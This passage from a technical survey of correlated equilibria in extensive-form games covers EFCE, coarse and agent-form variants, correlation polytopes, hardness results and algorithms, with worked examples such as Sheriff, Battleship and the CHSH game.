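The remedy is to withhold that information. In *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2008), von Stengel and Forges define a mediator who draws the same kind of joint plan but reveals each move only when the player reaches the information set where it applies. In *Computing Optimal Ex Ante Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Sequential Games* (2019), Celli, Coniglio and Gatti describe the moves as being in sealed envelopes, one for each information set.

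In the job application, suppose a fair coin toss determines which letter the company will accept. A strong applicant hears the name of that letter, while a weak applicant hears the name of a letter picked by a second, independent toss. The company hears "accept" if it receives the letter picked by the first toss, and "reject" otherwise.

Neither player can gain by disobeying. A strong applicant who obeys is certain to be accepted. A weak applicant told to send the "eager" letter still believes that either letter has a 1/2 chance of success, so both have an expected payoff of 3. When the company is told to accept, the applicant is strong with probability 2/3, so accepting has an expected payoff of 20/3, compared with 6 for rejecting. When it is told to reject, the applicant must be weak, so rejecting is better. The applicant's expected payoff is 3.5 and the company's is 6.5, for a total of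 10, compared with 6 under NFCE. No way of playing this game can produce an expected total above 10, because accepting a strong applicant creates 14 and every other outcome creates 6.

This is an extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) but not an NFCE. If the applicant received both envelopes at the start, it would no longer be an equilibrium. Half the time the strong type's envelope and the weak type's name different letters, and a weak applicant who sees this can turn certain rejection into certain acceptance by sending the strong type's letter.

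In games where a player moves several times, the definition must also settle what happens after a player disobeys the mediator's advice. That player gets no further advice and may play on however they like. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) specifies that the other players continue to receive theirs. They therefore keep following plans that the mediator drew before the game. These plans may well include responses to what they see, but the mediator cannot redraw them to punish the deviator. The deviator's only extra disadvantage is having to play the rest of the game without advice.

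Formally, let I be one of player i's information sets and a the move recommended there. Let β be any way of playing at I and at all the player's later information sets. An EFCE satisfies

E[uᵢ | I, a] ≥ E[uᵢ | I, a, then β]

for every I, a and β that can arise. The left side is the expected payoff from obeying throughout. On the right, the player switches to β on hearing a.

If the players have perfect recall, the mediator can stop advising a player who disobeys without monitoring play. Every information set that a player can reach after disobeying is one that their recommended plan would have avoided, so the mediator can leave those envelopes empty. Keeping the other envelopes sealed until the player reaches the matching information sets is a more serious requirement. Celli and colleagues point out that some groups cannot communicate during play, such as bidders colluding in an auction where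 messages between bids are illegal. Only the versions with a single message before play are practical for them.

### One agent for each information set

Forges had defined another equilibrium with local advice, the agent-form correlated equilibrium (AFCE), in 1993. It treats every information set as if a separate agent made the decision there, even when the same player owns several of them. Each agent is told one move and considers changing only that move, so a player who deviates at one information set still follows the advice at the others.

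In the job application, this makes no difference, because nobody moves twice in one play. In other games, it can make agreements stable that no sensible player would keep. For example, suppose a lone player can stay out for a payoff of 1, or go in and then choose between a good option worth 3 and a bad one worth 0. The advice "stay out, and choose the bad option if you ever go in" is an AFCE. Going in alone leads to the bad option and a payoff of 0, and changing the later choice alone has no effect because the player stays out. The player gains only by changing both moves, which is a deviation that EFCE covers and AFCE does not, so the advice is not an EFCE. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Converging to Forgiving Correlated Equilibria* (2022) likewise describes EFCE as stricter because EFCE does not restrict players to one-shot deviations.

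### Deciding before hearing

A mediator can also ask for a commitment first and give the advice second. Moulin and Vial introduced this idea for one-shot games in 1978, under what is now the name coarse correlated equilibrium. Celli and colleagues carried it over to trees in 2019 as the normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE). Before play, each player either commits to a plan they have not yet read or refuses and plays the whole game without advice. The refusing player must choose one strategy against the average behaviour of the others, so the condition is only that

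E[uᵢ(β, π₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)]

for every fixed plan β.

*Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm, 2019) added the move-by-move counterpart, the extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium (EFCCE). At each information set they reach, players must accept or refuse the next recommendation before hearing it. Accepting binds them for that move only, while refusing means they receive no more recommendations, as when a player deviates in an EFCE.

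| Concept | When the advice arrives | When the player decides | What a deviator may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCE | Whole plan, before play | After reading it | Follow any other plan |
| EFCE | Each move, at its information set | After hearing the move | Play freely from there, without advice |
| AFCE | Each move, at its information set | After hearing the move | Change that one move, then obey again |
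| EFCCE | Each move, at its information set | On arrival, before hearing the move | Play freely from there, without advice |
| NFCCE | Whole plan, before play | Before reading it | Follow any plan, without advice |

The job application example shows what an early commitment is worth to the company. In this variant, a coin toss still picks the winning letter and the mediator still names it to strong applicants, but names it to weak applicants with probability w instead of 1/2. The company prefers a small w. In an EFCE, w cannot be below 1/2, because a weak applicant would then do better by sending the letter the mediator did not name. An EFCCE has the same limit for a different reason. A weak applicant who declines to hear the recommendation and guesses a letter gets in half the time.

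In an NFCCE, the applicant must decide whether to commit before learning their own type. Committing gives 4 · 1/2 + 6w · 1/2 = 2 + 3w, and refusing gives 2.5, so w can fall to 1/6. The company's expected payoff rises from 6.5 to 7.5, and the applicant's falls from 3.5 to 2.5. Each company payoff is the highest possible in its kind of equilibrium. A weak applicant now gets in with probability 1/6 and would prefer to refuse, but can no longer do so after learning their type.

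In this example the mediator needs to enforce its advice, although Farina and colleagues describe one who "can recommend behavior but not enforce it". A weak applicant who commits, reads the plan and finds two different letters in it can see which one wins, and will send it unless something prevents this. *The power of mediators* (2025) describes mediators in coarse equilibria as having a "somewhat unnatural power" to make players follow advice they have received. A contract could provide that power, as could software that plays on the applicant's behalf. Without either, the company cannot get the extra point. The coarse versions can also be defended without a mediator. Celli and colleagues note that simple learning procedures produce coarse correlated equilibria in one-shot games.

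### Which sets contain which

Most of these concepts form a chain:

Nash ⊆ NFCE ⊆ EFCE ⊆ EFCCE ⊆ NFCCE.

The first step drops the requirement that the players draw their plans independently. Each later step removes some of the deviations available to them. An EFCE deviator switches to a fixed continuation when recommended a particular move. A player who has read the whole plan can make the same switch by replacing every plan that contains that move. So if no replacement of plans is profitable under a distribution, this switch is not profitable either.

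Farina and colleagues prove the next two steps by averaging. Refusing a move before hearing it amounts to making the same switch after every move the mediator might have recommended. If the switch doesn't benefit the player after any of those recommendations, it can't benefit the player on average. Refusing the whole plan amounts to refusing at whichever of the player's information sets comes first, so adding up the EFCCE inequalities for the sets that can come first gives the NFCCE inequality.

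The agent form branches off from this chain at EFCE, since every EFCE outcome is also an AFCE outcome. After one deviating move, an AFCE player goes back to obeying, and could learn something from the advice at information sets that their original plan avoided. The mediator can prevent this by always recommending the same fixed moves there. The EFCE condition then already covers the one-move deviation.

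Celli and colleagues stated a longer chain in 2019, in which every NFCCE was also an AFCE. Cheval and colleagues corrected this in their paper of 2025, revised in 2026, with a two-player game in which neither player sees the other's choice. Each picks d, s or ℓ:

| | d | s | ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **d** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **s** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
| **ℓ** | 2, 2 | 1, 5 | 0, 0 |

The mediator tosses a coin between (s, ℓ) and (ℓ, s), so each player expects 3. A player who refuses in advance expects 2 from d, 2.5 from s and 0.5 from ℓ, so both commit and the coin toss is an NFCCE. But a player who hears ℓ knows that the other will play s. Obeying then gives 1 and d gives 2, so the coin toss is not an AFCE. Every AFCE of this game gives each player exactly 2. A player obeys ℓ only if the other is sure to play d, which rules out (s, ℓ) and (ℓ, s). With those outcomes ruled out, a player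 also obeys s only if the other is sure to play d.

Each player has only one information set here, so hearing a move, hearing a whole plan and acting as an agent are equivalent. The coarse concepts differ from the rest only in when players decide whether to follow the recommendation. The containment also fails in the other direction, because "stay out" is an AFCE but not an NFCCE in the game with the lone player who should have gone in. Limiting deviations to one move and making players decide early loosen the definition in different ways, and neither resulting set of equilibria contains the other.

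The paper with the mistaken chain already contained a counterexample to it. Celli and colleagues use a game with a parameter k > 1, in which each player again has one information set:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | k, 0 | −k², 0 | −k², 1 |
| **Bottom** | −k², 0 | 1, 0 | −k², −1 |

A coin toss between (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Middle) is an NFCCE with a total payoff of (k + 1)/2. The column player gets 0 and could not expect more by committing to Right before hearing a recommendation, since Right would win 1 or lose 1 with equal probability. After hearing "Left", however, the column player knows that the row player is at Top and that Right pays a sure 1, so the coin toss is not an NFCE. The highest total payoff in any NFCE is 1, whatever k is. Each player has only one information set, so NFCEs and AFCEs coincide in this game, and the coin toss is not an AFCE either.

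### Higher totals and easier searches

The highest attainable total payoff never falls as we move along the chain, because each set of equilibria contains the one before it. In Celli and colleagues' game, the gain grows without limit. *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) gives the intuition for the step from NFCE to EFCE, which is that players who know less about the mediator's draw are easier to steer towards play that may hurt them.

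Farina and colleagues measured the gains in three families of two-player games. In Sheriff, a smuggler bargains with an inspector over a bribe. Battleship is a small version of the board game. In Goofspiel, players bid cards for prize cards, and a tied bid destroys the prize. These are the highest total payoffs in some of their instances:

| Game | EFCE | EFCCE | NFCCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriff, up to 10 illegal items, bribes up to 2, 2 rounds | 9.08 | 9.57 | 13.64 |
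| Sheriff, same limits, 3 rounds | 10 | 10 | 13.64 |
| Battleship, 2 × 2 grid, 2 rounds | −2.10 | −2.10 | 0 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In Goofspiel, the prizes are worth 10 in total, so an EFCE already avoids every tie that would lower the total payoff, and the looser concepts can't improve on it. In the other two games, nearly all of the improvement comes from making players commit before the game starts. Hiding only the next recommended move adds half a point in one instance of Sheriff and nothing in the rest of the table. The job application follows the same pattern: the company's best payoff is 6.5 under both EFCE and EFCCE, and 7.5 under NFCCE. Much of what the loosest concept offers is therefore available only to a mediator who can enforce players' commitments.

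Every Nash equilibrium is a normal-form correlated equilibrium, which matters for computation. The players in a Nash equilibrium draw their plans independently, so a player's own plan reveals nothing about the others' plans, and every plan in use is already a best response to the others' strategies. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) proves an approximate version: if no player can gain more than ε by leaving the Nash profile, no replacement of a single recommended plan adds more than ε to a player's expected payoff.

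Finding a Nash equilibrium therefore solves the problem of finding one correlated equilibrium of any of the five kinds, so the latter is never essentially harder. Some conversion is still needed. Each behavioural strategy must be turned into a lottery over whole plans, and Koller and Megiddo showed in 1996 how to do this in polynomial time with no more plans than the tree has leaves. With many players, the list of all combinations of these plans may still be exponentially long, and with three or more the exact Nash probabilities may be irrational. Cheval, Horn and colleagues avoid the irrational numbers by starting from an approximate Nash equilibrium. To avoid the long list, they build a distribution over a small number of combinations that gives every deviation the same gain as the full list would, then adjust its probabilities to obtain an exact NFCE.

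The chain does not help with the threshold problem in the same way. An algorithm for the best Nash equilibrium gives only a lower bound on what a mediator can achieve. In the job application, it would return a total of 6, while an EFCE reaches 10.

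## 2008: the polytope of correlation plans and where its short description ends

A linear program that finds the best EFCE directly needs variables that represent everything the mediator might recommend. One variable for each joint pure plan is enough, but that means about 1.1 trillion variables for the game with 20 cards. In 2008, *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* replaced these variables with a much smaller set by extending the sequence form from one player to two.

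### One number for each pair of sequences

In the sequence form, each number is the probability that a player's plan contains all the moves of one sequence. A correlation plan ξ extends this to pairs of sequences, one from each player. For a sequence σ of player 1 and a sequence τ of player 2, ξ(σ, τ) is the total probability of the joint pure plans in which player 1's plan contains every move of σ and player 2's plan contains every move of τ.

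Many pairs of sequences have no bearing on the game, so the correlation plan has entries only for relevant pairs. Two information sets of different players are connected if some path from the root passes through both. A pair of sequences is relevant if at least one of them is empty or if their last moves are at connected information sets.

These entries are enough to compute payoffs. The players' sequences leading to a leaf end at information sets on the same path, so they form a relevant pair. The pair's entry, multiplied by the probabilities of any chance moves on the path, is the probability that obedient players reach the leaf.

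The number of entries is at most the product of the two players' sequence counts, so it grows at most quadratically with the size of the tree. In the 20-card game, each player has 41 sequences and every pair is relevant, which makes 1,681 entries. The restriction to relevant pairs leaves out more entries in games with many moves. Farina, Ling and colleagues (2019) describe a small version of Battleship in *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* in which the players have 741 and 917 actions. These actions form about 680,000 pairs, but only 35,241 pairs of sequences are relevant.

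Each entry of a correlation plan is a sum of probabilities of joint plans, so the set of all correlation plans, over every distribution the mediator could use, is a polytope called the correlation polytope. Its corners come from joint pure plans and have only 0s and 1s as entries. A linear program needs a description of the polytope by inequalities, which a list of corners doesn't directly provide.

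### The von Stengel-Forges constraints

Von Stengel and Forges start from the flow constraints of the sequence form. Write σ_I for player 1's sequence on arrival at information set I, and σ_I a for the same sequence followed by action a. Define τ_J and τ_J b in the same way for player 2. The constraints are ξ ≥ 0 and

ξ(∅, ∅) = 1
Σ_a ξ(σ_I a, τ) = ξ(σ_I, τ)
Σ_b ξ(σ, τ_J b) = ξ(σ, τ_J).

The second line applies to every information set I of player 1 and every sequence τ of player 2 that is empty or ends at a set connected to I. The third line is the same with the players swapped. If we arrange the entries in a table with player 1's sequences as rows, each column contains a sequence-form strategy of player 1, except that the entry for the empty sequence is ξ(∅, τ) instead of 1. Each row has the same structure for player 2. For the 20-card game, this gives 1,641 equations.

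Every correlation plan satisfies these constraints, because a player's plan that contains σ_I and specifies a move at I contains exactly one of the actions there. It is harder to determine whether every table of numbers that satisfies them is a correlation plan.

We can check by trying to fill the mediator's envelopes so that they reproduce the table, working down from the root. If the other player's envelopes so far contain τ, we draw action a at I with probability ξ(σ_I a, τ) / ξ(σ_I, τ), and the flow constraints ensure that these probabilities add up to one. This becomes difficult when a new envelope must match two of the other player's envelopes at once, because the table specifies how the new move should pair with each of them but not with both together. If the connections between information sets form a loop, the last envelope in the loop may have to meet two incompatible requirements.

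Without chance moves, the troublesome loop cannot occur. Let I and I′ be two information sets that player 1 reaches after the same sequence of their own moves, and let J and J′ be two such sets for player 2. Then only player 2's moves can determine whether play reaches I or I′, and only player 1's moves can determine whether it reaches J or J′. Suppose I comes before J on some path. Player 2's sequence at J then includes the move that led to I and not to I′, so no path goes through both J and I′. If J comes before I instead, the same argument with the players swapped shows that no path goes through both I and J′. In either case, the loop I–J–I′–J′ is missing a link.

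This is why the short list describes the correlation polytope exactly in two-player games with perfect recall and no chance moves.

### The linear program for the best EFCE

The incentive constraints must ensure that no deviation covered by the definition of an EFCE is profitable. Suppose player 1 hears the recommendation a at I and disobeys. Let s = σ_I a be the sequence that player 1 was supposed to complete. Player 1 then receives no further recommendations and can learn more about the mediator's draw only from player 2's moves. For each leaf after I, the joint probability that the mediator recommends s and that player 2's plan allows play to reach the leaf is ξ(s, τ), where τ is player 2's sequence at the leaf. The pair (s, τ) is always relevant because the path to the leaf goes through I.

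The deviator's best continuation is therefore a best response in the sequence form, with entries of ξ as coefficients. Duality turns it into linear constraints, just as it did in the poker game. For each information set K of player 1 from I onwards, we introduce a variable v_s(K), an upper bound on what the deviator can earn from K. For every action c at K, it must satisfy

v_s(K) ≥ Σ_z u₁(z) ξ(s, τ_z) + Σ_L v_s(L).

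The first sum covers the leaves z that follow c without another move by player 1, and τ_z is player 2's sequence at z. The second sum covers player 1's next information sets L after c. Obeying pays at least as much as deviating if

Σ_z u₁(z) ξ(σ_z, τ_z) ≥ v_s(I),

where z now ranges over all leaves that follow a at I, and σ_z is player 1's sequence there. Both sides include the probability of the recommendation, so no division is necessary. In a one-shot game, where each player has a single information set, these inequalities are Aumann's incentive constraints.

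The program maximises the sum of (u₁(z) + u₂(z)) ξ(σ_z, τ_z) over all leaves z, subject to the flow constraints and the incentive constraints of both players. It has polynomially many variables and inequalities, so the best EFCE of a two-player game without chance moves takes polynomial time to compute. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Farina and Sandholm, 2020) explains that the best EFCCE and NFCCE are solutions to linear programs over the same polytope with different incentive constraints.

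NFCE doesn't fit this scheme. A player who has read a whole plan bases their beliefs about the opponent on all of it, including moves at information sets that the plan never reaches. The correlation plan doesn't specify how those moves combine, and adding a constraint for every whole plan would make the program exponentially long again.

### Two bits and an impossible plan

A small game with chance moves shows how the short list fails. Chance deals bit x to player 1 and bit y to player 2, independently and with equal probabilities. Each player sees only their own bit and answers with a bit, a for player 1 and b for player 2. Both win 1 if a XOR b equals x AND y, that is, if the answers differ when x and y are both 1 and agree otherwise.

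Physicists call this the CHSH game, after the initials of the four people who published the idea behind it in 1969. *Belief-Invariant and Quantum Equilibria in Games of Incomplete Information* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2016) discusses it as a game in which both players want the same thing.

A joint pure plan fixes four answers, a₀ and a₁ for player 1's two possible bits and b₀ and b₁ for player 2's. To win in all four cases, the plan would have to satisfy

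a₀ XOR b₀ = 0, a₀ XOR b₁ = 0, a₁ XOR b₀ = 0, a₁ XOR b₁ = 1.

Each answer appears twice on the left, so the XOR of all the left sides is 0, while the XOR of the right sides is 1. Every plan therefore loses in at least one case. If both players always answer 0, they lose in only one case, so the best winning probability is 3/4, even for a lottery over joint plans.

Now consider this table of entries:

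| | b₀ = 0 | b₀ = 1 | b₁ = 0 | b₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a₀ = 0** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **a₀ = 1** | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **a₁ = 0** | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **a₁ = 1** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Every entry that pairs one answer with the empty sequence is 1/2, and ξ(∅, ∅) is 1. All the flow constraints then hold. For example, the entries for a₀ = 0 and a₀ = 1 in the first column sum to 1/2, as do those for a₁ = 0 and a₁ = 1. Yet the players win with certainty, because the table is zero wherever they would lose.

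If we try to fill the envelopes, the table's requirements form a loop and contradict each other. If a coin toss sets a₀, the table requires b₀ = a₀, a₁ = b₀ and b₁ ≠ a₁, so b₁ must differ from a₀. But the table also requires b₁ = a₀. All four requirements arise because chance, and not a player, chose both bits. If the players chose their own bits, each plan would need only one bit and one answer per player, and the sixteen entries would be the probabilities of sixteen joint plans.

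The table does describe advice that a mediator could give after learning x and y. The mediator would toss a coin for a and set b to a XOR (x AND y). Each player would see a fair coin toss and learn nothing about the other's bit. Auletta and colleagues call such advice belief-invariant, and for this game the flow constraints are equivalent to that condition. This condition is weaker than requiring the mediator to fill all the envelopes before chance moves. Players who share entangled quantum particles fall between the two and win with probability about 0.85, according to *Monogamy of nonlocal quantum correlations*.

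The short list describes a polytope that contains the correlation polytope but can have extra corners. Farina and Sandholm prove that the two polytopes coincide exactly when every corner of the larger one has only 0s and 1s as entries. In the two-bit game, the larger polytope has 24 corners. Sixteen are joint pure plans, and the other eight include entries of 1/2, as the table above does.

One further inequality excludes this table. In any real plan, the eight entries at which the pair wins add up to at most 3, but here they add up to 4. Seven similar inequalities, obtained by relabelling the bits and answers, exclude the other false corners. For larger games, *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* (2020) notes that the full set of inequalities is not known in general.

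The job application has the same pattern of connections, with two information sets for each player and two actions at each, so the short list is inexact there too. This doesn't affect the best total payoff, because no way of playing can exceed 10 and an EFCE reaches it. In the four-clause game, the short list gives only the trivial upper bound of 1 on the probability of winning. If each clause names either of its variables half the time and the truth value always satisfies the clause, every flow constraint holds and the pair wins with certainty, but the best real plan wins only 3/4 of the time.

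### Hard with chance, and sometimes without it

In the clause game, the best EFCE is the best joint plan, which is NP-hard to compute. Von Stengel and Forges used this to show that computing the best EFCE of a two-player game with chance moves is NP-hard. This result limits how far one could repair the list.

They also proved that finding the best NFCE is NP-hard even for two players without chance moves. The clause game needs a random clause, so without chance the players themselves must supply the randomness. A guessing contest with high stakes can force them to do so. One construction of this kind works as follows, for a formula with n clauses:

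1. Player 1 secretly picks a clause.
2. Player 2, who has not seen it, guesses which clause it is.
3. Player 1, who has not seen the guess, names a variable of the clause.
4. Player 2 hears the variable and sets it to true or false.

If the guess is right, player 1 pays player 2 a stake M = 4n². Each player also receives 1 if the truth value satisfies the clause. The stake only moves money between the players, so their expected total payoff is twice the probability that they satisfy the clause.

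If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, the players can pick and guess uniformly at random and use that assignment. This is a Nash equilibrium with a total payoff of 2, and therefore also an NFCE.

Suppose instead that no assignment satisfies the formula. In an NFCE, player 2 reads all the truth values in their plan before guessing. If those values gave away much about the clause, player 2 would use them to guess better. Two deviations make this precise:

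- Player 1 can ignore the advice and pick a clause at random, which would make player 2 guess right with probability 1/n. This could cost player 1 at most 1 in the clause game. In equilibrium, player 2 therefore guesses right with probability at most 1/n + 1/M.
- Player 2 can switch to whichever clause is likeliest given their plan, again at a cost of at most 1. The probability of the likeliest clause is therefore at most 1/n + 2/M on average.

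If the most likely clause has probability barely above 1/n, the least likely clause can't have probability far below 1/n. Its average probability is at least 1/n − 2(n − 1)/M, which is more than 1/(2n). If the formula is unsatisfiable, every plan of player 2 leaves some clause unsatisfied, so the players fail with at least that probability and their total payoff is below 2 − 1/n. An algorithm that finds the best NFCE would therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

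In an EFCE of the same game, the mediator picks the clause and the guess independently and uniformly, then puts the truth value that satisfies the clause in player 2's envelope for the variable player 1 will name. Player 2 opens this envelope only after guessing, when it can no longer help in the contest. The total payoff is 2 for every formula, satisfiable or not. Revealing advice late therefore both raises the best total and removes the computational difficulty.

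With a third player, the problem is hard again even without chance moves. According to Farina and colleagues, the 2008 hardness result for EFCE covers games with more than two players. A game in which the third player chooses the clause shows why. The third player receives 1 if the pair fails, and each member of the pair receives 1 if it succeeds. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the third player can ignore the advice, choose a clause at random and make the pair fail with probability at least 1/n, so every EFCE must give the third player at least 1/n. The expected total payoff is 1 plus the pair's probability of success, so it is at most 2 − 1/n in this case, while for a satisfiable formula it can be 2.

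### No short list, even with extra variables

Unless P = NP, the hardness of the clause game implies that, as for a team, no polynomial-time algorithm can list the inequalities of the correlation polytope for two-player games with chance moves. There can be no polynomial-time separation test either, because the ellipsoid method could use it to find the best joint plan in polynomial time.

This argument does not rule out a short list that is hard to find, or a short description in more dimensions, since a polytope with a huge number of faces can be the projection of one with few. Avis and Tiwary (2013), in *On the extension complexity of combinatorial polytopes*, rule out both possibilities for an important case, without assuming anything about P and NP.

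A polytope from quantum physics is, in game terms, the correlation polytope of a game in which chance deals each player one of n signals, every pair of signals can occur, and each player answers yes or no. The 20-card game has this form with n = 20. For some constant c > 0, every description of this polytope by linear inequalities needs at least 2^(cn) inequalities, even if it uses extra variables.

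The bound comes from the cut polytope, which describes the ways to divide a set of points into two groups. Requiring both players to give the same answer to the same signal restricts the correlation polytope to one of its faces. This face describes which signals share an answer, and it is a cut polytope. A face never needs a longer description than the whole polytope, so the lower bound also applies to the correlation polytope.

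Fiorini and colleagues had proved the bound for cut polytopes in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Polytopes in Combinatorial Optimization* (2011). The proof uses a table with a row for each inequality and a column for each corner. Each cell contains the slack, which is the difference between the two sides of the inequality at that corner. Mihalis Yannakakis had shown that a description with r inequalities exists exactly when this table is a sum of r simpler tables. Each cell of a simpler table is the product of a nonnegative number for its row and a nonnegative number for its column, so the nonzero cells form a rectangle.

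For the cut polytope, part of the slack table has a row and a column for every string of n bits. If two strings both have a 1 in exactly k positions, their cell contains (k − 1)², which is zero only when k = 1. Covering all the nonzero cells with rectangles that avoid the zeros takes exponentially many rectangles.

This result is stronger than the NP-hardness argument in that it needs no unproven assumption, but weaker in that it doesn't rule out a fast separation test. For example, the matching polytope, which describes the ways to pair up points of a network, also has no short description, even with extra variables, yet it is easy to optimise over.

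### The mediator against a deviator

For games without chance moves, the 2008 program runs in polynomial time, but a quadratic number of variables can still be too many for a computer. Farina and colleagues recast the problem as a zero-sum contest between a mediator and a deviator. The mediator chooses a correlation plan. The deviator chooses a player, a recommendation to disobey and a way to play afterwards, and wins whatever that player gains by the deviation. The payoff is linear in each side's choice when the other's is fixed, so this is a saddle-point problem of the form

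min over ξ, max over y, of a function that is linear in ξ and linear in y.

The contest always has value 0. The mediator can prevent any gain because every game has an EFCE, and the deviator can always get 0 by choosing a deviation that changes nothing. Replacing the deviator's maximisation with its dual recovers the 2008 linear program.

The new form permits a simpler algorithm. At each step, it finds the most profitable deviation in one pass up the tree and adjusts ξ to make that deviation less profitable. The adjustment may violate the flow constraints, and restoring all of them at once takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm restores player 1's constraints, player 2's constraints and nonnegativity in turn. This procedure converges, but Farina and colleagues knew of no bound on how long it takes.

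They also introduced Battleship and Sheriff as test games and examined what the best mediators do in them. In one version of Battleship, each player hides a ship on one of three squares and fires up to two shots. A player gains 1 for sinking the other ship and loses 2 if their own is sunk, so the total payoff is highest when both ships survive. This happens with probability 1/9 in the best Nash equilibrium and 5/18 in the best EFCE, giving expected totals of −8/9 and −13/18.

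The mediator achieves this by telling players to miss on purpose. Player 1's first recommended shot hits with probability only 2/27, while a shot at one of the other two squares would hit with probability 25/54. But player 2 sees where the shot lands, and player 2's envelopes for unexpected shots contain the square where player 1 was told to hide. If player 1 deviates and misses, player 2 therefore sinks the ship immediately. Deviating has an expected payoff of 25/54 − 2 · 29/54, or about −0.61, compared with −1/9 for obeying.

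In Sheriff, a smuggler loads illegal items worth 5 each and then offers bribes over one or more rounds. Only the last bribe counts. The sheriff either accepts it or inspects the cargo, in which case the smuggler pays a fine of 1 per item. When the cargo can hold at most two items and bribes go up to 2, the best EFCE gives the smuggler 8 and the sheriff 2. If there is only one round, raising the capacity to five items lowers these payoffs to 2.28 and 1.26. The smuggler would now be tempted to load more than the mediator recommends, and the sheriff has to inspect more often.

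Extra rounds solve this problem because the early bribes can serve as a passcode. The smuggler learns the code only after loading the recommended cargo, and the sheriff inspects if the code is wrong. With two rounds and bribes of 0, 1 or 2, a smuggler who disobeys guesses the code with probability 1/3. Suppose the advice is to load two items, which earns 8. Loading five would earn 23 with probability 1/3 and −5 otherwise, about 4.3 on average, so the smuggler obeys. With a capacity of ten, loading ten items would earn 48 or −10, about 9.3 on average, so the smuggler would disobey. A third round makes nine codes possible, and loading ten items then loses money on average. This is why the best total payoff for this capacity was 9.08 with two rounds and 10 with three.

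For the computing times, Farina and colleagues compared their algorithm with Gurobi, a commercial solver, on a machine with 64 cores and 500 GB of memory. These are the times for larger versions of Battleship until no constraint was off by more than 0.001:

| Grid, shots per player, ship length | Relevant pairs | Linear program | Saddle-point algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2, 3 shots, length 1 | 35,241 | 2 s | 3 s |
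| 3 × 2, 3 shots, length 1 | 3.89 million | 3 min 24 s | 52 s |
| 3 × 2, 4 shots, length 1 | 26.4 million | 43 min | 23 min 24 s |
| 3 × 2, 4 shots, length 2 | 111 million | Out of memory | Not solved in 6 hours |

The saddle-point algorithm has its largest advantage over the solver when a rough answer is enough. In the 26.4-million-pair game, it reached an accuracy of 0.1 in under three minutes, while the solver again needed about 43 minutes. In a version of Sheriff with 10 million pairs, it reached the loosest tolerance in 83 seconds, compared with 1,662 seconds for the solver. However, it failed to reach the tightest tolerance within an hour, while the solver reached it in about half an hour.

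Most of the algorithm's time went into restoring the flow constraints. Farina, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Regret Minimization Algorithm for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, avoided this step by building each correlation plan from the top down, splitting the probability at one information set after another in an order that never leads to a conflict. Some of the flow constraints then hold automatically. Each new plan satisfies every flow constraint from the start and can be built in time proportional to its number of entries. The method covers two-player games without chance moves, where the short list is exact.

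## 2008 to 2025: finding one extensive-form correlated equilibrium

Computing the best EFCE is NP-hard in games with chance moves or more than two players, but finding an arbitrary one is much easier. In *Computing an Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium in Polynomial Time* (2008), Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an EFCE for any number of players, with or without chance moves. They adapted Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's method for one-shot games with many players. The method turns a proof that an equilibrium exists into a computation, and it needs no description of the correlation polytope.

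### A linear program too wide to write down

Take a one-shot game in which 20 players have two actions each. A correlated equilibrium assigns a probability to each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of actions, but there are only 40 incentive constraints, two for each player. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden drop the requirement that the probabilities add up to one and maximise their sum instead:

maximise Σ_s x_s subject to Ux ≥ 0, x ≥ 0.

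The matrix U has a row for each incentive constraint and a column for each combination s. If some nonzero x satisfies the constraints, so does every positive multiple of it, so the sum has no upper limit. Dividing such an x by its sum gives a correlated equilibrium. If there is no such x, the maximum is 0.

The dual has one variable for each incentive constraint and one inequality for each combination:

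Uᵀy ≤ −1, y ≥ 0.

By duality, this system has no solution exactly when the game has a correlated equilibrium. It has 40 variables and about a million inequalities, a shape that suits the ellipsoid method. In Chicken, let y₁ belong to the row driver's switch from Yield to Dare and y₂ to the switch back, with y₃ and y₄ for the column driver. The dual inequalities are

−y₁ − y₃ ≤ −1 (Yield, Yield)
2y₁ + y₄ ≤ −1 (Yield, Dare)
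y₂ + 2y₃ ≤ −1 (Dare, Yield)
−2y₂ − 2y₄ ≤ −1 (Dare, Dare).

The middle two are plainly impossible for nonnegative numbers. With a million inequalities, we need a systematic way to find a contradiction.

### Refuting every candidate

Suppose someone proposes a solution y. Read its entries as switching rates, so that a player moves from action i to action j at rate y_ij. Such a process always has a stationary distribution, in which as much probability leaves each action as enters it. Let every player draw an action independently from their own stationary distribution, and call the resulting product distribution x. If u(i) is a player's expected payoff from action i against the others' draws, that player contributes

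Σ_i u(i) · [x_i Σ_j y_ij − Σ_j x_j y_ji]

to the average of the left sides of the dual inequalities, weighted by x. The bracket is the outflow from i minus the inflow, so it is zero. The whole average is therefore zero. If y satisfied all the inequalities, the average would be at most −1, so y is not a solution.

In Chicken, take y = (1, 1, 1, 1). Each driver switches equally fast in both directions, so the stationary distribution gives each action probability 1/2. The four left sides are −2, 3, 3 and −4, and their average is 0.

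The full algorithm, which its inventors named "ellipsoid against hope" because it searches for a solution that cannot exist, works as follows:

1. Run the ellipsoid method on the dual. At each centre y, compute the product distribution and use the averaged inequality, which y violates, as the next cut.
2. Stop when the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution. This takes polynomially many cuts, say L of them.
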